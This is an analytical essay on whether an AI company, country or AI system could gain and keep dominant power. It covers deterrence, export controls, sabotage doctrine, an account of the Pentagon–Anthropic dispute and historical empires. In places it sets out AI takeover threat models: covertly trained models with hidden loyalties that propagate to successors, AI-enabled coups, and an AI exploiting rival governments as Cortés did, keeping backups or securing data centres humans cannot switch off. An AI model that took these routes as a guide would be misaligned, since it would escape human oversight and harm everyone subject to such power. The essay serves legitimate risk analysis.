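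## Whether others could stop an actor that is pulling ahead

People could still refuse to obey a company with the best AI in the world or a country whose economy doubles every year. To dominate them, the company or country would have to defeat them by force, cut off something they can't do without, or, within its own country, replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation rulers have always needed. Its opponents could respond with anything from a tax to a missile strike, but several of these responses work only if they come early.

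### Military superiority

A country with ten times its rival's economic output would have ten times the defence budget if both spent the same share of output on defence. That might be enough to conquer a rival without nuclear weapons. A nuclear power is much harder to conquer, because the attacker has to destroy or disable almost every warhead before anyone can launch it.

Suppose a rival has 200 warheads, and a surprise attack has a 99% chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying them all is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. For a 90% chance of destroying all 200, the attacker would need about a 99.95% chance against each one. This calculation treats the warheads as separate targets. An attacker who could break into the command system might disable them all at once, but could hardly test the method beforehand.

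Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) worry in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state with a monopoly on superintelligence could overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents by inventing new superweapons. They also consider a state that dominates everything short of nuclear war. Its rival might launch nuclear missiles to stop an invasion, but probably not over a hacked bank or a blockaded ally. By winning every dispute of that size, the leading state could gain a great deal without giving its rival enough reason to use nuclear weapons.

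Nuclear weapons are also of little use for stopping another country's economic growth. Nobody would believe a threat to destroy its cities because its share of world output had risen from 60% to 70%.

### Withholding what others need

Cutting off a service gives a supplier power only while the customer has no alternative. Suppose losing its AI provider would cost a country 5% of its output until it found a replacement. If finding one took a year, the country would lose 5% of a year's output and might give in to a demand worth 3%. If it took two months, the country would lose less than 1% of a year's output and should refuse the same demand.

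At present, a country that lost access to the leading models could switch to open ones a few months behind, provided it had chips to run them on. Withholding chips is therefore more effective than withholding models, and the United States already restricts exports of advanced chips. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments track AI chips much as they track material for nuclear weapons, partly to keep the chips from terrorists.

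Countries that want to stop a leader can restrict exports that it needs. The Netherlands can refuse to license the export of ASML's machines, and in 2025 China tightened its export licensing of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. But an embargo doesn't remove the chips a leader already has. The leader can still try to improve its software on a fixed stock of hardware, the case Eth and Davidson analysed. Nobody knows whether progress would then speed up or stall. In Sytsma's simulations, strong controls stopped most runaway leads that did not depend on self-improving AI, but few of those that did.

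### Replacing the people who can refuse

In August 1991, Communist hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union. Elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this obstacle to seizing power, because a leader with enough capable AI systems would no longer need soldiers, civil servants and workers to cooperate.

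AI could also make a plot easier to keep secret. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people, and each has a 1% chance of refusing or warning somebody. The chance that none of them does is about 1 in 23,000. If AI does the work of 990 of them, the chance rises to about 90%.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways a small group might get the AI it needs for a coup. A head of state could order the armed forces to use AI that obeys him personally, even when his orders are illegal. Or someone at an AI company could secretly train a model to be loyal to them, and the army might later buy it. Since AI systems help to build their successors, the hidden loyalty could pass from one generation to the next. Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking and designing weapons. The group wouldn't have to automate a whole army, since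 a few battalions have been enough for past coups when the other forces stayed out.

The three propose training AI to refuse to help with a coup, having auditors look for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the most capable systems. Copies of one model would probably all refuse or all obey. If the training worked, they could refuse more reliably than human soldiers, who may be frightened or bribed into obeying. But if someone had tampered with the training, there might be nobody left to refuse.

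A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-Enabled Coups* adds that an AI-enabled coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI to take power for itself. The plotters would have to trust the AI to carry out the coup, and they couldn't easily use other people to keep it in check.

Replacing people with AI gives a ruler control at home, but foreign armies would remain. The replacement could still make the country more dangerous to its neighbours, since a ruler who didn't need public support could spend far more of the country's output on weapons.

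### What a government can do to a company

A government can slow a company's growth by taxing it. Suppose a company's assets grow by 25% a year and everyone else's by 5%. An annual tax of 16% of the company's assets would bring its growth down to 5%, because 1.25 × 0.84 = 1.05. The company would try to move its assets to a country without the tax.

Breaking up a monopoly can take years. The US government sued Google over its dominance of internet search in 2020 and won in 2024, but in 2025 the judge declined to make Google sell its browser. If a company's lead were doubling every year, it would grow 32-fold in those five years. Nationalisation could be much faster, but it would hand the lead to the government intact. The government could also order the company's data centres to shut down, but it might hesitate if hospitals and power grids depended on them.

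In 2026 the US government showed that it could put heavy pressure on an AI company that tried to limit the use of its models. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In late 2025, the Pentagon demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), on February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

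After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

Hegseth had made the designation under two laws, and the courts reached opposite conclusions about them. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the California court struck down the designation under one law and blocked the wider bans, ruling that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. The government had originally argued that Anthropic could access its models after delivering them, but by then nobody disputed that it couldn't. Anthropic's usage policy was only a contract term, and the company had no technical means of enforcing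 it.

In September, the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion stressed the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. A model's training could make it do this even if its maker had no way to switch it off. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao had both emphasised how unpredictable AI is at the hearing in May. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought Hegseth had overreached, and she dissented.

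On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports its argument that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, sides with the government. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses. The request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant it.

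Whoever finally wins in court, the government cut Anthropic, a leading AI company, off from federal business within days, and the courts took months to decide whether that was legal. But the government still wanted the product. The Pentagon kept negotiating with Anthropic after announcing the ban, and by August officials were discussing how to work with the company on its new model, Mythos. Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, and his position would have been weaker if no other model had been nearly as good.

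The dispute is weaker evidence about whether a government would stop a company from becoming dominant. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude more freely, and it might not have objected to a company that did everything it asked while pulling ahead of everyone else. Anthropic's refusal to help with certain uses of force and surveillance also resembled the Soviet troops' refusal. The easier it is for a government to punish or replace such a supplier, the less protection suppliers can offer against a ruler who wants to use AI for a coup.

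### Sabotage as a deterrent

No country can tax or nationalise a company in another powerful state. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to threaten sabotage instead, and they call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, others would disrupt the project. They might first spy on it, then secretly corrupt its training runs. If that failed, they could openly launch cyberattacks on its power supply, and finally bomb the data centres.

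The threat is mutual because sabotage can reverse the order of the race. If the follower is six months behind and sets the leader back by a year, the follower is now six months ahead and becomes the obvious target. In theory, this deters both from trying to win the race, since neither can expect to finish it.

To keep this standoff from turning into a war, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states tell one another how they would escalate, so that nobody mistakes an attack on a data centre for the start of a wider one. They also suggest that states build large data centres far from cities and agree on inspections that would let a state prove it isn't attempting superintelligence.

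Critics doubt that states would know when to act. There may be no sign as clear as a missile launch that an AI project is about to become dangerous. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and data centres, the easiest things to watch, are poor guides to how close a project is to superintelligence. Moonshot nearly matched GPT-5 with perhaps a tenth of the training compute, which supports this point. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* adds that the rules of engagement are far less clear for AI than they were for nuclear weapons.

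A state that saw the danger would still need to be able to stop it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* points out that the MAIM plan works only if outsiders can detect and interrupt some stage of AI progress early enough to prevent superintelligence. If the decisive stage is a few months of AI improving itself inside one company, outsiders might see it too late.

Better security could undermine the plan too. Companies have good reason to protect their models from theft, and much of that protection would also keep out saboteurs. If AI projects became very hard to hack or infiltrate, rivals could threaten them only with missiles. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that this situation would be dangerously unstable. A government might then have to choose between doing nothing and bombing a nuclear power on the basis of uncertain intelligence.

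*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies to critics of MAIM that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned its AI lead into a permanent advantage. It argues that states will be tempted to sabotage one another whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a policy, and that agreed rules would make this less dangerous. This is a good argument for the rules, but it doesn't show that the threat of sabotage would stop anyone. It also assumes that states recognise a dangerous lead and act on it, which they have not always done.

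### Why a rival might fight early

War is destructive, so there is usually some peaceful settlement that both sides would prefer. The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, found essentially two reasons why rational states might fail to reach it: they hide how strong or determined they are, or they can't trust each other to keep the deal.

Suppose a leader and a rival are dividing the total value of all the income the world will ever have. The rival has a 40% chance of winning everything if it fights now, and war would cost each side 10% of the total. Fighting is therefore worth 30% of the total to the rival (40% − 10%) and 50% to the leader (60% − 10%). Any lasting deal that gives the rival between 30% and 50% is better for both of them than war.

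Now suppose the leader will have superintelligence next year, and the rival will be helpless. The leader can promise to keep sharing, but nothing will make it keep the promise. The most it can reliably offer is all of this year's income. If each year's income counts for 0.9 times as much as the previous year's, the total is worth ten times this year's income:

1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 10

This year's income is therefore worth 0.1 to the rival and fighting is worth 0.3, so the rival fights, even though both sides would be better off if the leader could make a binding promise to share.

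Powell (2006) finds the same mechanism behind several kinds of war, including preventive wars and surprise attacks. In each, power is about to shift so quickly that the state gaining it can't offer the other enough in advance to prevent war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and concludes that there is a significant risk of war just before one state develops it.

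The speed of the shift matters. If the rival will still have a chance p of winning next year, it can still insist on a deal worth at least p − 0.1 then. The leader can buy peace this year if

0.1 + 0.9(p − 0.1) ≥ 0.3

which requires p to be at least about 32%. So if the rival's chance of winning falls from 40% to 33% in a year, the leader can compensate it, but if it falls to 30%, no offer is large enough.

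A commitment would have to be hard to undo once the leader was stronger. The leader could share its AI throughout development, so that the rival never became helpless, or place some of its data centres under joint control. A treaty alone would add little, since the leader could ignore it a year later.

Inspections would help if the rival's fears were mistaken. Suppose the rival doesn't know whether the leader's project is dangerous. If it is harmless, the rival's chance of winning a war will still be 40% next year, but if it is dangerous, the rival will be helpless by then. Even if the leader offers all of this year's income, the rival should attack if it thinks the dangerous case is more than about 26% likely. Inspectors who could bring that estimate below the threshold would prevent a needless war. But if they found that the leader was about to pull ahead, they would confirm the rival's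 reason to attack, unless the leader also agreed to stop.

### Leads that provoke no response

A leader that conceals its progress avoids this problem. In the same example, a rival that wrongly expects to be just as strong next year will settle for 30% of this year's income and then find itself helpless. AI companies already keep their best models to themselves for months, and a government project could be even more secretive. But secrecy can backfire, because a rival that suspects a hidden breakthrough may attack even if there isn't one.

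An actor that pulls ahead slowly can succeed even if its rivals see it happening. If a rival's chance of winning a fight falls by seven percentage points a year, the leader can make it a better offer than fighting each year until it is too weak to resist. The leader would have to give up most of the world's income for the first four years and a fifth of it in the fifth year, but could keep all of it afterwards. If the rival's chances fell more slowly, the annual payments would be smaller. A leader whose trade is making its rivals richer might already be giving them enough to keep them from fighting, even if it doesn't intend to.

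MAIM is also badly suited to stopping a gradual lead. It is designed to stop a particular project, but a country that is using robots and factories to outgrow the rest of the world has no single data centre whose destruction would restore the balance. Rivals would have to attack much of its economy, even though their reason to attack would be only slightly stronger than it was the year before.

If there are many rivals, each may wait for someone else to act. Suppose stopping the leader would bring each of ten countries a benefit of 2, but whichever country did it would lose 5. The benefits would total 20, yet no country would gain by acting alone. They could agree to share the loss, but the leader could offer one of them a better deal to stay out.

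Resistance is even harder to organise if many AI systems are gradually taking over people's work, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. A government would have to restrain its own businesses and officials, because there would be no rival to deter and no single company to seize. Those businesses and officials would each be giving up something useful, and the government might need the help of the same AI systems to restrain them.

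## What past cases of entrenched dominance show

Qin China, the East India Company and Standard Oil all grew until no competitor could stop them, and all three eventually lost their position. Cases like these give some idea of how long dominance has lasted and what has ended it, but they can't settle what an AI could do. Some causes of decline, such as the death of a ruler, might not apply to an AI.

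### How long empires last

In 2011 the complexity scientist Samuel Arbesman studied the lifespans of 41 ancient empires. They lasted 220 years on average, according to Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution*. Fourteen lasted less than a century, while Elam, in what is now Iran, lasted about a thousand years. The lifespans roughly fit an exponential distribution, in which the share of empires that survive for at least t years is

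e^(−t/220)

We would expect this pattern if an empire had the same chance of ending every year, however old it was. That yearly chance, the hazard rate, is 1/220, or about 0.45%. At this rate, about 15 of the 41 empires should have ended within a century, which is very close to the actual number.

*On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) found the same pattern among 168 empires, which lasted a mean of 298 years and a median of 210. Most lasted less than three centuries, and these typically grew to one and a half times their starting size and stayed there until they ended, so a large territory did not mean that an empire was safe. Longer-lived empires shrank somewhat over the last fifth of their existence.

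Other researchers disagree that the risk is constant. In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues found that a premodern state's risk of ending rose steeply over its first two centuries and then levelled off. They used a database of 324 states, and a second database of 291 gave similar results, according to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024). They also disagree with Ciliberti about the causes. His model suggests that large empires usually fall to rare outside shocks, such as invasions or natural disasters. In Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), the archaeologist Tim Kohler, one of Scheffer's co-authors, says such shocks are often "just triggers", whose effect depends on the condition of the society they hit.

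Neither study found that dominance becomes more secure the longer it lasts. If some empires were sturdier than others, the fragile ones would fall first, and the survivors' average risk of collapse should go down. Since it didn't, either all empires were about equally fragile or individual empires became more fragile with age.

The data on empire lifespans are rough. Arbesman used a list that the political scientist Rein Taagepera compiled in the 1970s. Book and Sword's *Be Careful with Rein Taagepera's Lists of Largest Empires* (2020) says that the English-language sources of that time were very Eurocentric and that later researchers have not checked whether all his empires still belong on the list. The list gives the Persian Empire of Cyrus and Darius 320 years, about a century more than the usual dates allow. Ciliberti counts Rome and Byzantium as one empire but counts each Chinese dynasty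 separately.

It is also difficult to decide when a state has ended. Scheffer et al. count some cases in which a new elite merely took over the government, a change that the people it ruled might hardly have noticed. A form of domination can last much longer than any of the people or families who hold it. China's dynasties changed, but emperors and their officials governed much of the country, with interruptions, from 221 BC until 1912.

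### Rising powers that nobody stopped

Many scholars of international politics have accepted balance-of-power theory, which holds that when one state threatens to dominate, the others combine against it. Their evidence came mostly from modern Europe. In *The Balance of Power in World History*, Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007) tested the theory with eight case studies from elsewhere, including Assyria, ancient India, Rome and the Americas before and after Columbus. The usual outcome was hegemony, meaning that one state effectively controlled the foreign policy of others. After reviewing four books on the subject, the political scientist Daniel Nexon likewise concluded in *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (Duck of Minerva, 2009) that the evidence contradicts the stronger versions of the theory.

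Rulers had many reasons not to resist, besides the hope that others would do the fighting. Some joined the rising power for a share of the spoils. Rulers often couldn't tell which state was the real threat, and helping to defeat one would-be hegemon could clear the way for another. Copying the leader's army or tax system might have saved a weaker state, but its nobles would have lost some of their privileges, so they opposed it. The rising state could also bribe its enemies' officials or offer one member of an alliance a separate deal.

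In ancient China, the state of Qin's rivals formed several alliances against it, but Qin repeatedly broke them up, and by 221 BC it had conquered all six of the other major states. Its ruler became the First Emperor and gave the country a single script, currency and system of officials. When he died in 210 BC, two courtiers forged an order that put a younger son on the throne. Peasants and former nobles rebelled, and the dynasty was gone by 206 BC.

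Qin defeated every serious rival inside China but kept its position for only 15 years. The empire depended on one man's authority and on the labour of people who hated him. If AI had done the work of his soldiers and officials, the rebels would have had a much harder time. But even with obedient AI, the emperor would still have had to worry about who could give it instructions in his name, as the forged order shows.

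### Small forces and large empires

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and two years later captured Tenochtitlan, the capital of an empire of several million people. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with 168 men. Kokotajlo discusses these conquests in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* because he thinks people oversimplify how a takeover works by assuming that an actor needs more power than the rest of the world combined.

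Kokotajlo also cites Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized some of the most important ports around the Indian Ocean between 1507 and 1515, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers. He argues that Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso had somewhat better technology than their enemies but owed much of their success to experience. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands and much of the Caribbean, and Pizarro could copy what Cortés had done. They knew whom to befriend and when they could get away with breaking a promise, while their opponents had never met anyone like them. If somewhat better technology and more experience were enough, an AI might need only a modest advantage in technology and strategy.

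The most common objection is that disease explains much of the Spanish success. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in 1520 and killed the new Aztec emperor about 80 days into his reign. An epidemic had probably killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac a few years before Pizarro arrived, and two of his sons then fought a civil war. Kokotajlo replies that even if disease had killed nine people in ten, the survivors would still have vastly outnumbered the Spanish. But an empire that loses that many people may lose an even larger share of its power, because the dead include its generals, messengers and farmers.

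He also points out, correctly, that disease didn't help Albuquerque. But Albuquerque wanted ports, not a large inland territory, and his ships carried heavier guns than most vessels in the Indian Ocean. His conquests show how a small force can control trade routes, which is a much smaller achievement than ruling the people who use them.

Local allies are a bigger problem for the argument. By Kokotajlo's own estimate, they made up 98% of Cortés's army. Many came from Tlaxcala, a neighbouring state that had fought the Aztecs for decades. In a sense, the Aztecs' old enemies defeated them with Spanish help, which weakens the claim that 500 men beat an empire. But this may make the case more relevant to AI, because a weak newcomer entered an existing conflict, made itself useful to one side and ended up ruling both. An AI wouldn't need its own army if it could do the same with rival governments.

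Cortés's allies couldn't see where the alliance would lead, partly because they knew nothing about Spain's earlier conquests, whereas people today have at least thought about AI takeover. The Spanish also had a steady supply of ships, weapons and settlers from Spain, which the Aztecs couldn't attack, and this helped them turn a victory into lasting rule. An AI would need some equivalent, such as data centres that its human allies couldn't switch off.

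Spain ruled Mexico for 300 years, but the Spanish crown removed Cortés, who had conquered it, from its government within a few years. Rival Spaniards murdered Pizarro, who had conquered Peru, in 1541. Spanish rule on the American mainland began to collapse after Napoleon invaded Spain in 1808 and deposed its king. Colonists, many of Spanish descent, had developed interests of their own and fought for independence. An AI that governed distant places through copies of itself might avoid this kind of revolt, as long as the copies kept the same goals.

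### Britain's industrial lead

Britain was the first country to industrialise. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated how each country's share of world manufacturing changed.

| Year | Britain | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 4.3% | 0.8% | 3.5% |
| 1860 | 19.9% | 7.2% | 4.9% |
| 1880 | 22.9% | 14.7% | 8.5% |
| 1900 | 18.5% | 23.6% | 13.2% |
| 1913 | 13.6% | 32.0% | 14.8% |

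Coal, a large navy and a worldwide trading network helped Britain stay ahead for much of the nineteenth century. Parliament also tried to keep industrial technology from spreading abroad, as Davidson thinks a country leading in AI would have to do with its own technology. It forbade skilled workers to emigrate until 1824 and banned the export of many kinds of machinery until 1843.

These laws didn't work. In 1789 Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, sailed to the United States having memorized the design of the machines. By the end of the following year he had a mill running in Rhode Island. Later, British firms sold machines abroad and British investors helped pay for American railways. The United States and Germany had more people than Britain and plenty of coal, so once they had the technology they could build larger industries. British manufacturing kept growing,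 but its share of world manufacturing fell.

If AIs did most of the research and engineering, a company would have fewer employees who could take its knowledge to a rival, as Samuel Slater did when he brought British textile know-how to the United States. But Slater had to rebuild the machines and train people to use them, while a stolen AI model is already trained and can be used as soon as the thief has chips to run it. Chips give a modern leader an advantage that Britain lacked, because few countries can make advanced ones, whereas Britain's competitors could mine their own coal.

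A follower also needs time to learn. American warships forced Japan to open its ports in the 1850s. The Japanese bought foreign ships, hired foreign engineers and rebuilt their army and government, and in 1905 they defeated Russia. The technological gap between Japan and the West was arguably no smaller than the one between the Incas and the Spanish. But the Japanese had half a century to close it, while the Incas had only months between Pizarro's arrival on their coast and the capture of their emperor.

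### The American nuclear monopoly

For four years after its first test in July 1945, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. It could have tried to keep its monopoly by attacking the Soviet Union or threatening to. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to use the threat of war to make the Soviets accept international control of atomic energy. The American government proposed such control in 1946 without the threat, and the Soviet Union refused.

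An American attack on the Soviet Union would have been harder than it may now seem. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found in declassified records that the United States had just nine atomic bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and 50 in mid-1948. All were kept in pieces, and a team of 39 needed about two days to assemble one. In May 1949 a committee of American officers estimated that a planned attack on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30–40% of Soviet industry but would not make the country surrender or stop its army from overrunning western Europe.

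American leaders also thought they had more time. The CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviets tested their first in August 1949. Spies inside the Manhattan Project had passed on the design of the Nagasaki bomb, which Soviet scientists copied. Even a leader who expected the monopoly to end soon would have had to persuade a country tired of war to kill millions of people in a nation that had recently been its ally.

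The case shows that a leader won't necessarily try to make a brief advantage permanent. But a lead in AI might be more useful than a lead in atomic bombs, because AI can help to improve AI. An AI might also be able to disable a rival's computers without killing anyone, which would remove one of the strongest reasons for restraint. It would still have to guess how long its lead would last, as the United States did, and it could be wrong by years.

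### Companies that outgrew their competitors

Queen Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company in 1600 to trade in Asia. It became a ruler in 1757, when Robert Clive and about 3,000 soldiers defeated the much larger army of Bengal at Plassey. Clive had already arranged for Mir Jafar, one of the enemy's commanders, to hold back his troops. Eight years later, the Mughal emperor granted the company the right to collect Bengal's taxes. The taxes paid for soldiers, who conquered more land to tax. By 1803 the company had about 200,000 soldiers, roughly twice as many as the British army, according to the historian William Dalrymple.

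The British government took control of the company in stages. In 1772 the company ran out of money and asked for help, and Parliament attached conditions to the loan. Parliament later created a board to supervise the company's rule, ended its monopoly of trade with India in 1813 and made it stop trading altogether in 1833. In 1857 many of the company's Indian soldiers rebelled, and the following year the crown took over its territory and army.

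The East India Company had ruled India for a century, and Britain went on ruling it for nearly another. A higher authority ended the company's dominance but kept that dominance for itself. AI soldiers might have spared the company the rebellion of 1857, but they wouldn't have freed it from Parliament, which could amend its charter and had rescued it from bankruptcy. A company with powerful AI would be harder to control if it never needed a loan and had no legal privileges to lose.

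John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil controlled roughly 90% of American oil refining by about 1880. It had large, efficient refineries, bought competitors, built pipelines and got secret discounts from railways. But its share had already fallen to about 64% by 1911, when the Supreme Court ordered its break-up into 34 companies. Prospectors had found huge oil fields in Texas, Oklahoma and California, and new firms such as Gulf and Texaco had grown around them. The successor companies' combined share fell further, to around half by the early 1920s.

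The government therefore broke up Standard Oil when its monopoly was already weakening, some 30 years after its peak. Rockefeller kept shares in the successor companies and became richer as their prices rose. Better technology might have helped Standard Oil find the Texan oil first, but it would still have needed to lease the land from its owners. For an AI company, the equivalent of a new oil field would be a better algorithm discovered outside the company. If the company's own AIs made most of the discoveries, outsiders would make such discoveries less often.

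Most companies disappear much sooner. *The mortality of companies*, which followed more than 25,000 publicly traded North American firms, found that about half were gone within a decade of going public, including those that other firms bought. The risk hardly depended on age, so, as with empires, a company that had survived for a long time wasn't noticeably safer than a new one. Nor was it noticeably more fragile, although some researchers expect old companies to become so because they accumulate rules and outdated relationships with customers and suppliers, and others think a company adapts so well to one kind of market that it struggles when the market changes.

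### Six centuries of Florentine fortunes

Family fortunes can outlast both companies and governments. Barone and Mocetti (2021), in *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run*, matched the surnames in a Florentine tax survey of 1427 with those of people who paid tax in the city in 2011. The elasticity of earnings between the two groups was about 0.04. This means that if one family earned ten times as much as another in 1427, its descendants earn about 10% more today, since

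10^0.04 ≈ 1.10

People whose ancestors were at the 90th percentile in 1427 earn 5% more than those whose ancestors were at the 10th, and have about 12% more property wealth. They are also less likely to fall to the bottom. People are still more likely to be lawyers, bankers, doctors or goldsmiths if many people with their surname had that profession in 1427.

These differences are small, but it is remarkable that any remain after about 20 generations. If each generation had passed on half of its proportional advantage, only a millionth would be left. For 0.04 to remain, each must have passed on about 85%. Barone and Mocetti suggest that this is partly because social mobility was much lower before industrialisation.

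People who share a surname aren't always related, but mistaken matches should make the link across the centuries look weaker than it is. The estimate did rise slightly when Barone and Mocetti gave rare surnames more weight. The data also leave out families that died out or moved away, though the surnames Barone and Mocetti could match had roughly the same earnings and wealth as those they couldn't.

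The Florentine evidence only partly supports the argument that wealth can keep compounding until its owner dominates everyone else. A small part of the original advantage survived wars, plagues and several changes of government, but the rest disappeared. Heirs divide estates, spend them and differ in ability. An AI managing a fortune could keep it intact and reinvest the returns for centuries, if courts continued to recognise the owner's claim.

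### Winners, losers and missing cases

People remember Cortés and Pizarro because they succeeded. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida, and only four members of his expedition reached Mexico overland. In Chile, the Mapuche killed two Spanish governors in the sixteenth century and kept much of their land until the 1880s. Someone who studied only these failed campaigns would conclude that small forces almost never prevail.

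The larger studies have a similar problem. The empires in Ciliberti's data were, on average, already about two thirds of their maximum size when the data begin, and states that tried to build an empire but failed early are mostly missing. His figures therefore show how long dominance lasted once a state had it, but not how often attempts succeeded.

Studies of empires that have ended also can't include one that never ends. Scheffer and his co-authors studied only premodern states, partly because they needed to know when each had ended. Using their data to argue that every empire must fall would therefore be circular. The fact that no ancient empire has survived is better evidence. As Taagepera observes, few states have lasted even a thousand years, and the Mongol and British empires were enormous but brief.

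No past ruler had the means to dominate the whole world or could fill the government with copies of himself, as MacAskill's imagined Stalin does. A Roman emperor had to rely on generals and governors who had their own ambitions. History has no cases of dominance by copies of a single mind, so the closest comparisons are what caused past regimes to decline.

### What ended these positions

An AI that escaped one cause of decline would still face the others.

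| Cause of decline | Examples | What AI might change |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | Britain's industry, the American bomb | Fewer people would know the secrets, but a thief could copy a whole model |
| Succession | Qin, many Roman emperors | An AI needn't die, but people or other AIs could alter it |
| Overextension | Possibly the British Empire | Officials would cost much less |
| Revolt | Qin, Spanish America, the East India Company | Machines could replace disloyal soldiers and workers |
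| Rival coalitions | Napoleonic France, Nazi Germany | AI could help either side |
| Higher authority | The East India Company, Standard Oil | Little, unless the company no longer needed the state |

AI would probably make the most difference to succession. *Power laws in the Roman Empire* cites research finding that 43 of 69 Roman rulers died violently. An emperor's heir might be incompetent, and anyone with an army could hope to take the throne. Even a peaceful dynasty can run out of heirs. The Medici, who had risen from banking to rule Florence, lost Tuscany when the family's last grand duke died childless in 1737.

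An AI could keep backups of itself and never need an heir. But to stay ahead, it would have to keep building more capable versions, and each of these would be a kind of successor. It would need to make sure each new version had the same goals, a problem AI developers haven't solved for their own models.

Overextension is harder to measure. Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, describe an empire's growth with the equation

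growth rate = r(1 − e^(αt))

where r is its early rate of expansion and t is the number of years since its peak, which is negative before the peak. The exponential term stands for the burden of administration. It starts out tiny, cancels the expansion at the peak and then makes the empire shrink. For Britain, α is about 7% a year, so the burden doubles roughly every ten years. This is close to the growth of the Colonial Service, which had about 1,000 officers overseas around 1900 and nearly 18,000 posts in 1954.

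The curve fits all 14 of their empires, but they smoothed the data first. They removed some sudden losses of land as probable quirks of record-keeping, including the 90% that Portugal lost between 1820 and 1822. Portugal really did lose that land when Brazil became independent. The curve also fits Nazi Germany, which collapsed mainly because the Allied armies defeated it, not because of its bureaucracy. The Colonial Service could have grown in response to unrest and demands for better government, which would make its growth a symptom of Britain's difficulties as much as a cause.

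If the equation is right, cheap AI officials would delay decline without preventing it. Suppose AI cut Britain's burden to a tenth but the burden kept growing at 7% a year. It would be back at its old level in

ln(10) / 0.07 ≈ 33 years

AI could prevent decline altogether only if it kept the burden from growing faster than the empire. This is conceivable because much of the burden came from coordinating people who were far apart and wanted different things.

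Revolt matters more as an empire runs out of foreign enemies. In the simulation in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, 30% of states collapse from within and their neighbours annex the rest. But all of the largest empires collapse from within, because hardly any other state is strong enough to invade them. This result is partly built in, because the simulation assumes that a growing population produces more would-be leaders than there are positions for. The result still fits the fall of Qin, and it points to internal collapse as the main danger for an actor that has already defeated everyone else.

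AI soldiers and workers would greatly reduce that danger, and an AI ruler could avoid producing ambitious rivals by running only as many copies as it had jobs for. It would still be vulnerable to a fault that affected all the copies at once, whereas a Roman mutiny usually began with a few legions, and the emperor could send others to put it down.

Coalitions have been less reliable than revolts, but they did defeat Napoleon and Hitler. Kaufman and his co-authors note that Europe kept its balance of power partly because large states from its edges, above all Russia and the United States, joined in when one country threatened to dominate. The international system now covers the whole world, so no new great power is left outside it to join in. But a country with nuclear weapons may be able to resist without allies, which no enemy of Qin could do.

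## Whether a dominant position could last indefinitely

Past rulers could not record their intentions perfectly or guarantee that their staff stayed loyal. In their essay for Forethought, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make both possible. An institution with uncontested economic and military power could then pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

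The paper claims only that a dominant position could feasibly last indefinitely, not that this is likely. It also assumes an institution that is already dominant, for instance because most of the world's powers agreed to set it up.

### How an institution could keep its goals

The first step is to record the goals in enough detail. A written constitution has gaps, and once its writers are dead, nobody can ask them about problems they didn't foresee. With AGI, an institution could preserve a whole mind that understood the goals and could answer new questions about them. MacAskill, also writing for Forethought, compares this to replacing the US Supreme Court with the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton.

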